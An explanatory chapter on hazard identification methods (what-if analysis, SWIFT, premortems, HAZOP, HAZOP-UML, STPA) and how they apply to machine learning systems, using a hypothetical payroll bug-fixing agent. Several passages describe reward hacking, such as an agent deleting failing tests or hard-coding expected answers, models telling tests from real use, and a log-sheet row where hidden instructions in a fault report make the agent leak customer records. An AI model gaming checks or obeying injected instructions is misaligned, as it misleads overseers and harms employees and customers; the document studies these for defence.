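# Hazard identification methods for machine learning systems: what-if analysis, HAZOP and STPA

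## Hazard identification and why learned systems are harder to analyse

Hazard identification is the step in safety engineering that lists what could go wrong with a system before it does. Chemical companies do it before they build a plant, and aircraft makers do it before they fly a prototype, usually in a series of meetings to review the drawings. The meetings produce a list of ways the system could hurt people or destroy something they value, with the likely causes and existing protections for each. Engineers estimate likelihoods and choose remedies later, but neither step helps against a danger missing from the list.

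What-if analysis is a guided brainstorm and the least structured way to list hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design piece by piece with a fixed set of prompt words. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a diagram of who or what controls what. All three methods were developed for equipment and programs that people had designed part by part. Machine learning systems are produced differently, so they lack some of what these methods depend on.

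### A tank that can overfill

A school's oil heating system is enough to define the basic terms. The oil is stored in a tank in the yard. A pump on the delivery lorry fills the tank, and a float switch in the tank stops the pump when the oil reaches a set height.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected by a system regard as unacceptable, such as a fire or oil in the stream behind the school. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) have stakeholders name the losses before any analysis begins. Their examples range from death and injury to leaked information and dissatisfied customers. A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, leads to a loss. Oil above the rim of the tank is a hazard. On a dry day it may only make a mess, but in heavy rain it reaches the stream. The distinction matters because the school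 can't control the rain but can do something about the oil level.

The float switch may stick in the low position. This is a *failure mode*, a particular way in which a component or system does something other than what is wanted. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing such component faults as hazards, because a team that does so easily overlooks other causes. For example, a driver who holds down the override button overfills the tank even when the switch works.

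*Design intent* is the written statement of what a part of the system is supposed to do, such as "fill the tank to 90 per cent and stop". Without this statement, an analyst could not say that filling the tank to 101 per cent is wrong.

Chemical engineers often use "hazard" in another sense. The US Department of Energy's handbook, DOE (2004), defines a process hazard as an inherent chemical or physical characteristic with the energy potential to do damage. Under that definition, the hazard would be the oil's flammability, whatever the oil level. Software stores no energy of that kind, so Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard as a system state is the one that applies to it.

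*Screening* means deciding which identified hazards to study further, test, design out or set aside. DOE describes roughly sorting hazards by risk into clearly too high, clearly negligible and borderline. It recommends studying the borderline cases more closely, for example by checking historical records or interviewing operators. Historical records exist for tank overflows, but they may not exist for a new kind of AI system.

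### Where the methods came from

HAZOP developed in response to problems at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemical company. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that plants grew quickly in the 1960s and started up badly. One para-xylene unit took about three years to reach full capacity, and a vinyl acetate plant lasted less than six months from its first start-up. Ken Gee, a production manager, took "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, cites Kletz for the claim that this was the first recognisable HAZOP. Kletz was the ICI safety adviser who later promoted the method, and he often gets the credit for it. The work took three days a week for four months, and according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), the team had three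 members.

Sources differ slightly on when HAZOP began. A TU Delft history poster gives 1963, while Crawley dates its beginnings to 1964 and the first trial of the developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. Lihou (1990) traces the style of questioning to method study, a discipline for improving how people work, whose prompts were What? How? When? Where? and, to stimulate further thought, Why? According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, ICI's Lawley published the method in 1974. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England happened the same year. SCI reports that when the chemical engineers' professional body offered a HAZOP course to outsiders soon afterwards, it was fully booked. An industry guide followed in 1977.

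The history of what-if reviews is less clear. They come from the same industry and roughly the same decades, and they add some structure to an older practice in which experienced people looked over a design and said what worried them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls this older practice the "eyeball" approach. It says the industry relied on it for many years and that it did not work, because it depended on the team's experience and had no structure.

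STPA is newer and is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP in the 2000s and set it out in a 2012 book. She criticised older methods for splitting a system into parts, looking for the part that breaks, and tracing a chain of events from the breakage to the loss. That approach worked well for electromechanical equipment, but software made it possible to build systems that can have accidents even when every part meets its requirements.

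### What the analysts take for granted

DOE describes what-if analysis as a creative examination by a group of experienced individuals. The team has to think of everything that follows the words "what if", so anyone who relies on the analysis assumes that the team's experience covers the system. That assumption is probably reasonable for the school's oil tank, because a lorry driver, a caretaker and a heating engineer have between them seen most of the ways oil can spill.

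A HAZOP team assumes that problems are deviations from a known intent. In the procedure that Borrelli (2015) outlines for students in *HAZOP*, the team selects a component, notes its design intention, and combines a parameter such as "level" with a guideword such as "more" to get "high level". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of that deviation. The prompts make up for some gaps in experience, since "more level" comes up whether or not anyone present has seen a tank overflow. But the team has to know what the right level is, and it assumes that this level is safe. Leveson and Thomas object that an analyst cannot assume the specified functions are themselves correct.

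STPA is based on the assumption that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no component is broken. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, legs and engines all behaved as expected, but the software's model of the spacecraft did not match its actual state. Analysts can use STPA to look for such mismatches, but they must be able to say what the controller can command and what feedback it gets.

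### What a learned component is

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules, such as "if the level reaches 90 per cent, stop the pump", and an engineer can point to the line of code responsible. In machine learning, engineers instead write a training procedure, which sets the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them. The engineers supply *training data*, meaning examples or practice situations. In reinforcement learning they also supply a *reward*, a score that a program computes after the system has acted, and training adjusts the numbers so that actions that scored well become more probable. The result is a *policy*, a rule that takes what the system observes and gives the probability of each action it might take next.

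Training looks for values of the network's parameters, θ, that maximise the average reward, R, over the practice situations. Designers shape the policy's behaviour only through R, the choice of situations and the design of the training procedure. Nobody writes down the behaviour itself, so analysts mostly have to put the policy in a new situation to find out what it does there.

Suppose a company trains a language model (a network that produces text, including program code) to repair software. Each practice task is a program with some failing tests (small automatic checks that the program gives correct answers). The reward is 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. After training, the company deploys the model on the company's own code. We will call this system the bug-fixing agent.

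### Two ways for training to go wrong

The bug-fixing agent receives a reward of 1 whether it corrects the fault, deletes the failing test, or makes the program return the exact number that the test expects. The last two are examples of *reward exploitation* (also called reward hacking or specification gaming), in which a system scores well on the reward or test it is trained on without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

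*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is correct. The system learns a goal that fits its training data but differs from the intended one in new situations, where it remains competent. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

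The agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but going to the right-hand end earned the same score on every training level, so the scores could not distinguish the two goals. The difference is also hard to see from the agent's behaviour. In a later experiment with the same game, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the usual way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. That would look like partial success without the comparison to a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small gap may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

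*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a simple remedy. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere, but someone first had to consider that the position might matter.

### Which assumptions give way

A HAZOP looks for deviations from the design intent, so it can miss hazards when that intent is only partly specified. If the bug-fixing agent's design intent is "make the failing tests pass", deleting the tests is not a deviation. Changing the intent to "remove the fault and leave the tests alone" would make it one, but whoever wrote that would already have thought of the problem. A company that asks for a repair also has many unstated requirements, such as leaving the logging on and not emailing the customers, and no one can write them all out. The coin game adds a further difficulty,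 because the agent learned something else even though the intent was complete.

A HAZOP also needs parts with known jobs that the team can check, as the parts of the oil tank have. No engineer gave any one layer of a neural network the job of telling tests from program code, so the layer has no design intent to deviate from. Researchers can try to work out afterwards what the insides of a network do, but they cannot read this from a design drawing. STPA is easier to apply because analysts can treat the whole model as a single controller. They still have to work out how that controller represents the thing it controls, and with a network this is often a guess.

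The range of possible actions can also make a learned system harder to analyse. The float switch either stops the pump or does not, and a team can think through both cases, including what happens if the switch acts early or late. The bug-fixing agent writes text, which may be any command that the company's computers accept. An STPA team has to group these commands into a manageable number of kinds before examining them, and it can overlook a dangerous command when it does so.

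Retraining also undoes some of the hazard analysis. HAZOP began as a study of large continuous plants in steady operation, and Crawley says that teams who later treated batch processes the same way missed many of the possible outcomes. An engineer can usually mark a change to a plant, such as a new valve, on the drawing, but a retrained model may behave differently even though its diagram is unchanged.

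What-if analysis is weak here because it depends on experience, and experience with AI agents is limited and quickly goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so testing before release only partly makes up for this weakness.

Safety engineering has met a similar problem in human operators, whose behaviour nobody wrote down either, and both DOE and Leveson and Thomas include operators in their analyses. But engineers have longer experience of how operators err than of how learned systems do, and DOE can list mislabelled equipment, overtime and poor handovers between shifts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judge, without having measured it, that ordinary practices such as testing should work about as well for an AI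 system's mistakes as for human ones. By mistakes they mean harm the system causes unknowingly, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. They class harm that a system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of the word, as misalignment, and propose separate defences for it. Their judgement about mistakes would therefore probably not cover an agent that deletes a test in order to pass.

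### Before the first case

A review can miss a hazard even in equipment as simple as a tank. Crawley describes two salt-water tanks on an offshore platform that shared a vent line. The flow into the upper tank had roughly doubled over five years and its level controller was unreliable, so the platform's staff relied on the overflow pipe, a protective device, to control the level. During an upset, water got into the vent line and one of the tanks collapsed under vacuum. The investigators tested several explanations without success, then ran a HAZOP on the drawings. One guideword prompted a team member to consider the slope of the vent line, where a little trapped water had formed a seal and caused the collapse. Crawley concludes that a HAZOP would "probably not" have identified this hazard beforehand.

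Shah and colleagues argue that, for the most serious AI risks, developers cannot wait to see the harm happen before deciding how to prevent it. For these risks, a HAZOP is useful only if it identifies failures before they occur. Developers need to know whether a team with a training plan, a diagram and a list of prompts could have written down "deletes the test" or "runs past the coin" before any agent had done either.

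## Setting the scope and running a what-if session

Before the team meets for a hazard study, someone has to identify the losses to consider, decide where the system ends, write down what each part is for and choose who attends. Otherwise, the team will spend the meeting arguing about what the system is.

### The bug-fixing agent in detail

Suppose the company that trained the bug-fixing agent sells payroll software, which employers use to work out each employee's pay and tax every month. When a customer reports a fault, an engineer writes a test that fails because of it, and the report and the test together form a *ticket*. The agent starts with the ticket and a temporary copy of the company's code, the *workspace*. The model writes a command, and a program called the *orchestrator* runs it and returns the output. This repeats until two hours have passed or the model reports that it has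 finished. An engineer, the *reviewer*, then reads the code change and approves or rejects it. Approved changes go live overnight. The agent cannot put a change live itself.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as combinations of models, orchestrators, memory, tools and outside data, and warns that a failure in one component can spread to others. The bug-fixing agent has all of these components. Its memory is a file of notes that the model writes during one ticket and reads at the start of the next.

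The company trained the model on practice tasks that it built from public code. The reward program checked that every test passed by running whatever tests the model had left in the workspace. No reviewer took part in training. The company had thrown out the tasks with faulty tests, so in every practice task the failing test was correct and the fault was in the code being tested.

### Naming the losses

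Engineers who list losses tend to think first of broken equipment and wasted money. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and sorted the losses in their case studies into three groups. Safety-critical losses are deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as lost privacy or autonomy. Rismani and colleagues suggest consulting published lists of AI harms, industry regulations and the people affected.

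The payroll company settles on four losses:

- L1: employees receive the wrong pay.
- L2: personal data reaches outsiders.
- L3: the company or its customers lose records or code.
- L4: engineers lose time undoing bad repairs.

The employees in L1 work for the company's customers and have probably never heard of the company, so someone at the meeting has to keep them in mind.

### Drawing the boundary

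The boundary separates what the team examines from what it takes as given. Rismani and colleagues place it around parts of the system that someone can control. They give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up a fence on that roof but not on the house next door. For AI systems, they used three kinds of boundary, drawn around data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and model use.

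The choice of scope affects what a team can find. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test. A team studying use will see that the workspace lets the model delete test files and that a tired reviewer might miss the deletion, and can recommend locking the files. A team studying model development will see that the reward program ran only the tests left in the workspace, so deleting a test earned full marks. This suggests that training encouraged the deletion, and the team can recommend a different reward. A team studying data collection can discover that the company threw out the tasks with faulty tests, so the model has never practised on a correct program with a wrong test and nobody knows what it will do with one.

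Rismani and colleagues found it difficult to draw the boundary of the analysis around the model alone, because developers do not control what the network learns. A team that looked only inside the network would find little that anyone could change directly.

For the session below, the payroll company chooses the use boundary, which runs from the arrival of a ticket to the release of a change. The team can note causes in training, but the people who run the training have to follow them up.

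### Writing the design intent

The team next lists the parts inside the boundary and writes a design intent for each. It helps to note beside each intent what the part can actually do or receive, because many what-if questions come from differences between the two.

| Part | Design intent | What it can actually do or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Describe one fault and supply a test that fails because of it | Contains the customer's report word for word |
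| Model | Write commands that remove the fault and leave the rest of the program as it was | Can write any text |
| Orchestrator | Run the model's commands in the workspace, return the output, stop after two hours | Runs any command, including downloads from and uploads to the internet |
| Workspace | Hold a temporary copy of the code and its tests | Lets the model change every file, including the tests, and read a test database copied from real customer records |
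| Notes file | Carry useful facts from one ticket to the next | Keeps whatever the model writes, indefinitely |
| Test runner | Run every test and list the failures | Runs only the tests it finds in the workspace |
| Reviewer | Approve only changes that repair the fault | Sees the final change but not the commands that led to it |

### Who has to be in the room

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide to the structured version of what-if analysis, recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader, a recorder, technical experts and people with operating experience. The payroll company could manage with seven people.

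The engineer who trained the model knows what earned a reward and which practice tasks the company threw out. The engineer who built the orchestrator knows which other computers a command can reach. The reviewer knows how long a review takes on a Friday afternoon with thirty changes waiting. This person must do the reviews themselves, because a manager may know only the official procedure. A payroll specialist can tell whether a wrong figure is a rounding difference or an unpaid tax bill. A security engineer knows what is in the test database and who else has the password.

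The other two are the leader and the recorder. Crawley, in *Identification of Hazards*, expects the leader to draw quiet members into the discussion, cut it short when it becomes repetitive and watch for fatigue. The Ministry of Defence allows the leader of a narrow study to take the notes too, but recommends a separate recorder for studies longer than half a day, because a leader short of time produces incomplete minutes.

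At least one participant should have had no part in building the system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) advises this for HAZOP teams in its standard IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), and notes that designers may find it hard to look for problems in their own designs. At the payroll company, the security engineer could fill this role.

### The session, step by step

The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2020) describes a plain what-if analysis in which a team from several departments splits an activity into tasks or elements and brainstorms everything that could go wrong. This traditional form has no step for assessing the risks the team identifies. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) adds prompts, an order of work and a written record. The chemical industry developed SWIFT as a quicker alternative to HAZOP. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) later proposed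 it for healthcare in *Beyond FMEA*, as more efficient than failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team examines the ways each component or step can fail.

IEC's description and the Ministry of Defence's guide give roughly this procedure:

1. The leader prepares a list of prompts from accident reports, standards, laws and existing checklists.
2. The team agrees on the scope and, if necessary, splits the system into sections. It chooses smaller sections where the controls are complex or the consequences severe.
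3. The team goes over what it already knows: the hazards of the activity, previous incidents, existing controls and what happens when those controls fail.
4. The leader picks a category of question, starting with the one that seems most dangerous. The team calls out questions and the recorder writes them down, but nobody answers them yet, because answering interrupts the flow of ideas.
5. When the ideas run out, the leader uses the prepared prompts to find gaps.
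6. The recorder reads out each question. The team works out how the system would respond, what the consequences would be and whether the existing safeguards are enough.
7. If they are not, the team writes a recommendation that states the weakness and the objective, and leaves the solution to the designers.
8. After the last category, the leader asks whether anything else comes to mind.

The Ministry of Defence's guide is inconsistent about who should get the prompt list. One passage tells the leader to send it to everyone before the first session, while another says that the experts should not have it. The guide also warns that a team may rely on the list as a "cheat sheet", which is a good reason to let people think first and see the prompts afterwards.

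The guide's example is a ship taking on fuel from a tanker. The team asks what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The tank may overfill, and the only safeguard is the operator's training, so the team recommends that a second person check the destination before pumping starts.

### Ten questions about the bug-fixing agent

The original SWIFT categories, such as utility failures and loss of containment, suit a chemical plant. A blog post on quality management, *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), gives more general guidewords: the wrong person, place, thing, information, time, process or amount, and failures of controls or equipment. A team applying these guidewords to the bug-fixing agent could produce a log sheet like this one.

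| | Guideword | What if... | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong person | a stranger hides instructions for the model in a fault report? | The model sends customer records to the stranger (L2) | None; the reviewer does not see the commands | Ensure that no ticket can cause data to leave the workspace |
| 2 | Wrong place | a command reaches the live database? | Pay records are lost (L3) | Nobody has put the live password in the workspace, as far as the team knows | Check the code and its history for live passwords |
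| 3 | Wrong thing | the model changes or deletes the test and leaves the program alone? | The fault stays and pay is wrong (L1) | Reviewer | Ensure that changing a test cannot produce a pass |
| 4 | Wrong information | the failing test is out of date and the program is right? | The model breaks a correct tax calculation (L1) | Reviewer, if familiar with the tax rule | Confirm that the test is right before the agent starts |
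| 5 | Wrong information | the notes file contains a mistake? | The same bad repair turns up in many tickets (L4) | None; the reviewer does not see the notes | Limit how long a wrong note can affect later work |
| 6 | Wrong time | a change goes live the night before payday? | The error reaches payslips before anyone notices (L1) | None | Leave enough time before payday to correct an error |
| 7 | Wrong process | the model writes the expected answer into the program? | The test passes, but other employees' pay is wrong (L1) | Reviewer | Check each repair on cases that the model has not seen |
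| 8 | Wrong amount | the model rewrites 4,000 lines to repair one fault? | A new error goes unnoticed among the changes (L1) | Reviewer | Keep changes small enough to review properly |
| 9 | Failed control | the reviewer approves changes without reading them? | A faulty repair goes live (L1) | None | Find out whether reviewers notice planted errors |
| 10 | Failed equipment | the test runner crashes and lists no failures? | An unrepaired program appears to pass (L1) | None | Treat a missing result as a failure |

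The reviewer is the only safeguard in four of the ten rows, and row 9 covers what happens when that safeguard fails. A team that looked at each row separately might be satisfied with all four. The leader should read down the safeguard column before the meeting ends, because many rows may depend on one overworked person.

Several of the actions are checks for someone to make outside the session. In row 2, nobody in the room knows whether an old version of the code contains a live password, and the team would waste the afternoon trying to find out. Crawley likewise advises HAZOP teams to record the concern, move on and let someone investigate outside the meeting.

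### Starting from the failure

A confident team can dismiss a what-if question by saying that the event could not happen. A *premortem* rules out that answer because the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person silently writes down reasons for the failure for a few minutes, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until they have covered them all. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, popularised the exercise in 2007 for use at the start of a project.

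The leader might say that it is next March and the company has switched off the bug-fixing agent after 40,000 people received the wrong pay. The reviewer might write that by February nobody was reading the agent's changes, because the first 300 had all been fine. Few people would say that if asked "could the reviewers stop reading?", especially in front of their manager.

Chemical engineers reason similarly in a HAZID, a study of rare major accidents. According to Crawley, a HAZOP team may conclude that an event cannot occur, while a HAZID team assumes that any credible event will occur and works out which defences would have to fail.

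A premortem produces a set of stories and does not cover the system part by part, so it works better alongside SWIFT than in place of it. It could replace the "anything else?" question in the last step.

### How a session goes wrong

One question in the Ministry of Defence's fuel example is what happens if the pump casing fails in cold weather. The recommendation is to check whether the pumps are cast iron, because cast-iron pumps have cracked in the cold. Someone who didn't know about those failures would probably not have asked the question.

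The AI agent incidents that people remember are likely to be recent and well publicised. A team that meets the week after a newspaper story about a leaked database will ask a lot about leaks and little about tax tables. For the same reason, rows 3 and 7 of the log sheet are weak evidence for the method, since anyone who has read about coding agents would now think to ask about altered tests and copied answers. The leader can correct part of this bias by counting how many questions relate to each loss on the list. Seven of the ten rows lead to wrong pay and only one to leaked data, so the team should look for other ways that data could get out.

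Senior people can also steer the discussion. A HAZOP leader stays out of the technical argument, but a SWIFT leader may join in, often because they helped write the checklist. The Ministry of Defence warns leaders not to dominate. If the head of engineering leads the session and says that reviewers always read the changes, a reviewer who disagrees may well keep quiet. It helps to have people write down their questions before anyone speaks, as in a premortem, and to choose a leader who doesn't manage any of the participants.

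What-if analysis also has no clear stopping point. In a HAZOP, the leader colours in each line on the drawing once the team has studied it, so everyone can see what remains. A what-if team tends to stop when it runs out of ideas or time. The Ministry of Defence notes that a finished analysis is hard to check for oversights because there is no formal structure to audit it against.

The recorder could keep a grid of the nine guidewords against the agent's seven parts and mark each of the 63 combinations as discussed, meaningless or skipped. The ten questions above cover at most a few more than ten of them. Filling in the grid takes longer and brings the method closer to HAZOP, but a later reader could see which combinations the group skipped.

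Even a complete grid would not make the analysis deep. IEC cautions that SWIFT may miss complex or correlated causes and that its recommendations are often generic.

### Choosing between what-if, HAZOP and STPA

What-if analysis needs the least preparation of the three methods and suits the earliest stage. A company can hold a session when the training plan is one page long and changing the reward or the practice tasks takes almost no work. After training, the same change may mean training the model again.

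HAZOP needs more documents. IEC places it at the detailed design stage, when a full diagram exists but changes are still practical. Crawley allows two to three hours for each major piece of equipment, such as a pump with its connections, and no more than six hours of meetings a day. If each of the agent's seven parts took that long, the study would take 14 to 21 hours, or three to four days with the whole team present. Crawley says that typically only about 20 per cent of the points raised need action. HAZOP is worth the time when the parts have well-defined functions and a missed deviation could have serious consequences.

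A team can draw the STPA diagram from an early plan or from a system already in use. The method suits problems that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, such as when a reviewer relies on tests that the model can change. It can take a lot of staff time, though from fewer people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months.

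IEC suggests using SWIFT first to find the parts that warrant a HAZOP. The Ministry of Defence would consider HAZOP for sections with very complex controls, unusual equipment or severe potential consequences. The model and the orchestrator easily meet the first two conditions, while the ticket queue probably needs only SWIFT.

Retraining complicates the choice. Crawley recommends repeating all or part of a plant's detailed hazard study after some years, because many small modifications may together have invalidated the original design intent. The payroll company might retrain its model every month, and few companies would hold a four-day HAZOP that often. IEC says teams use SWIFT particularly to examine the consequences of changes. The company could therefore run a short SWIFT session after each retraining and repeat the longer study whenever the reward, the practice tasks or the agent's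 permissions change.

### What the EU and AI developers' own frameworks require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. It covers *systemic risks*, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may comply in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

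Companies that sign the Code promise to follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks. They list the risks that could come from the model, using general research, information about similar models, and reports of incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. They must also include certain risks that the Code specifies. For each risk on the final list, they write scenarios of how it could happen. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and community consultations as sources.

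The companies must complete this process at least before they put a model on the market, and they run lighter tests throughout its life. If they find a risk unacceptable, they add protections and start again by identifying risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

The measures on risk identification do not specify a method, so a company could use SWIFT, STPA or something looser, provided the process is structured. They also do not require a record of which parts of the system the team examined. The Code applies to models, not complete AI systems, although companies following it should consider other software that a model may foreseeably be built into. The payroll company would probably fall outside the Code, so it would have to set its own standard for the study.

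The large developers also publish their own safety frameworks. Mylius looked at the versions available in 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These frameworks mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius contrasts this with the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization, which call for systematic identification. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets excerpts from companies' public documents beside each measure in the Code's third draft, so readers can check what each company had published by July 2025.

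Mylius's finding may no longer hold, because companies that sign the Code must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner after a serious incident that indicates an unacceptable risk. The finding also covers only what the companies published. A developer may run careful studies internally and leave them out of its framework, and an outsider could only tell by seeing the log sheets.

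## HAZOP: applying guidewords to a machine learning system

The payroll company's what-if session covered whatever its seven participants thought of. In a HAZOP, the same people would apply every guideword to every part of the system. This takes longer, but it leaves a record of everything the team considered, including what it judged harmless.

HAZOP has an international standard, IEC 61882. BSI published the first edition in Britain as *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), and IEC published the current edition under the same title (2016). The method is no longer limited to chemical plants, and the worked examples in the 2016 edition include an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and the procedure for sounding a horn in a train yard.

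### The procedure

Once the team has agreed on the scope and written down the design intent, the examination goes roughly like this:

1. The leader chooses a node, and someone who knows it explains what it is supposed to do.
2. The team picks a property of the node, such as the amount of data passing through it.
3. The team combines the property with a guideword and asks what the resulting deviation would mean.
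4. If the deviation makes sense, the team works out its causes and consequences and notes any existing safeguards.
5. If the safeguards look too weak, the recorder writes down an action.
6. The team repeats this for the remaining guidewords, then for the other properties, and then moves to the next node.

This is the property-first order. IEC also has a flow chart for a guideword-first order, in which the team applies one guideword to all the properties before moving to the next. Both orders produce the same rows. Property-first is probably better for beginners, because the team concentrates on one property at a time.

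BSI describes deviations as "triggering devices" that get team members to imagine how something could go wrong. The recorder notes any solutions that come up, but solving the problems is not the meeting's main purpose.

Older worksheets use different terms. The 2001 edition calls a node a "part" and divides it into "elements". According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, the 2016 edition replaced "element" with "property", and both terms correspond to what process engineers call a "parameter".

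BSI defines design intent as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour". Desired and specified behaviour are usually the same for a pump, but they can differ for a machine learning system. In training the bug-fixing agent, the company specified that the tests should pass, but it wanted a repaired program. The team should record what the company wanted as the design intent.

The other definition is of harm, which in the 2001 edition means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Wrong pay hardly fits that definition. The 2016 edition describes HAZOP as a way to identify risks and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a team can include any loss it has named.

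### The guidewords

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guidewords adapted from the standard. The last column below adds a machine learning example of each.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a machine learning system |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that was intended happens, and nothing else happens either | A driving system's detector reports nothing when a pedestrian steps out |
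| More | Too much of a quantity | A coding agent changes thirty files to correct one line |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | The training data contain fewer night scenes than planned |
| As well as | Everything intended happens, with something added | An assistant books the flight and also emails the itinerary to a stranger |
| Part of | Only some of what was intended happens | Annotators label the cars in a picture but not the bicycles |
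| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | A hospital triage model puts the least urgent patient first |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | A translation model answers the question that it should translate |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Engineers stop training while the error is still falling |
| Late | Too late by the clock | A driving system recognises an obstacle when it can no longer brake |
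| Before | Too soon in a sequence | An agent edits a program before reading the fault report |
| After | Too late in a sequence | A filter checks a message that the system has already sent |

The guidewords overlap, so one person may file an unwanted email under "as well as" and another under "more". Guiochet argues that this doesn't matter, because the aim is to find the hazard, and any guideword that leads to it will do.

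Choosing the properties is harder. A chemical engineer starts with temperature, pressure and flow, which have units and can be read from gauges, but software has no standard set. Guiochet notes that the whole study depends on which properties the analyst picks.

### HAZOP-UML: taking the properties from a software model

Guiochet takes the properties from diagrams the engineers have already drawn. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a widely used notation for describing software, and HAZOP-UML uses three of its diagrams. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages that pass between a person and a machine. A state machine shows the machine's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

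One of the systems studied was MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. The task of standing up has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient" and "the patient holds both handles". Guiochet applies six guidewords to each, which gives 54 possible deviations.

Another condition is that the battery holds enough charge for the robot to help the patient up and down again. With the guideword "no", the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway. It stops halfway and the patient may fall, so the analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand and relying on the lowest estimate of the charge. With "other than", the battery is full but the robot wrongly detects a low charge and doesn't start. The patient is confused but unhurt, and the analyst recommended nothing.

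Messages have five attributes: order, timing, sender and receivers, any attached condition, and the values they carry. Each attribute has its own guidewords. "More" applied to a value means that the number is too high, while "more" applied to the receivers means that the message goes to too many of them. Guiochet does not use "more" or "less" for conditions, because a condition is either true or false.

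Guiochet reports figures for three robots. The table adds up the deviations from the use cases and sequence diagrams.

| | PHRIENDS, a mobile arm for workshops | MIRAS, the walking frame | SAPHARI, a mobile arm for factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
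| Separate hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each new message adds more than a dozen rows, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Even so, Guiochet reports that each study took less than half a month of one person's time. If that means 80 working hours, the analysts spent an average of less than two minutes per deviation on the factory arm and less than five on the walking frame.

They managed this partly by having one analyst fill in each worksheet. A colleague then revised it, and robot and domain experts checked the resulting hazards and recommendations. The analyst also kept a list of assumptions for the experts to confirm. This takes much less staff time than using a full team, but it gives one person a lot of influence. The analyst for the workshop arm found a meaning for 45 per cent of the deviations and the analyst for the factory arm for only 6 per cent, although Guiochet describes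 the projects as similarly complex. Some of that gap may come from differences between the analysts rather than the robots.

Guiochet compared the results for the walking frame with an earlier list of hazards that a safety analyst and robot experts had drawn up in a workshop. The earlier list contained six of the sixteen hazards identified with HAZOP-UML. The ten new ones included the risk that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison by the laboratory that developed the method.

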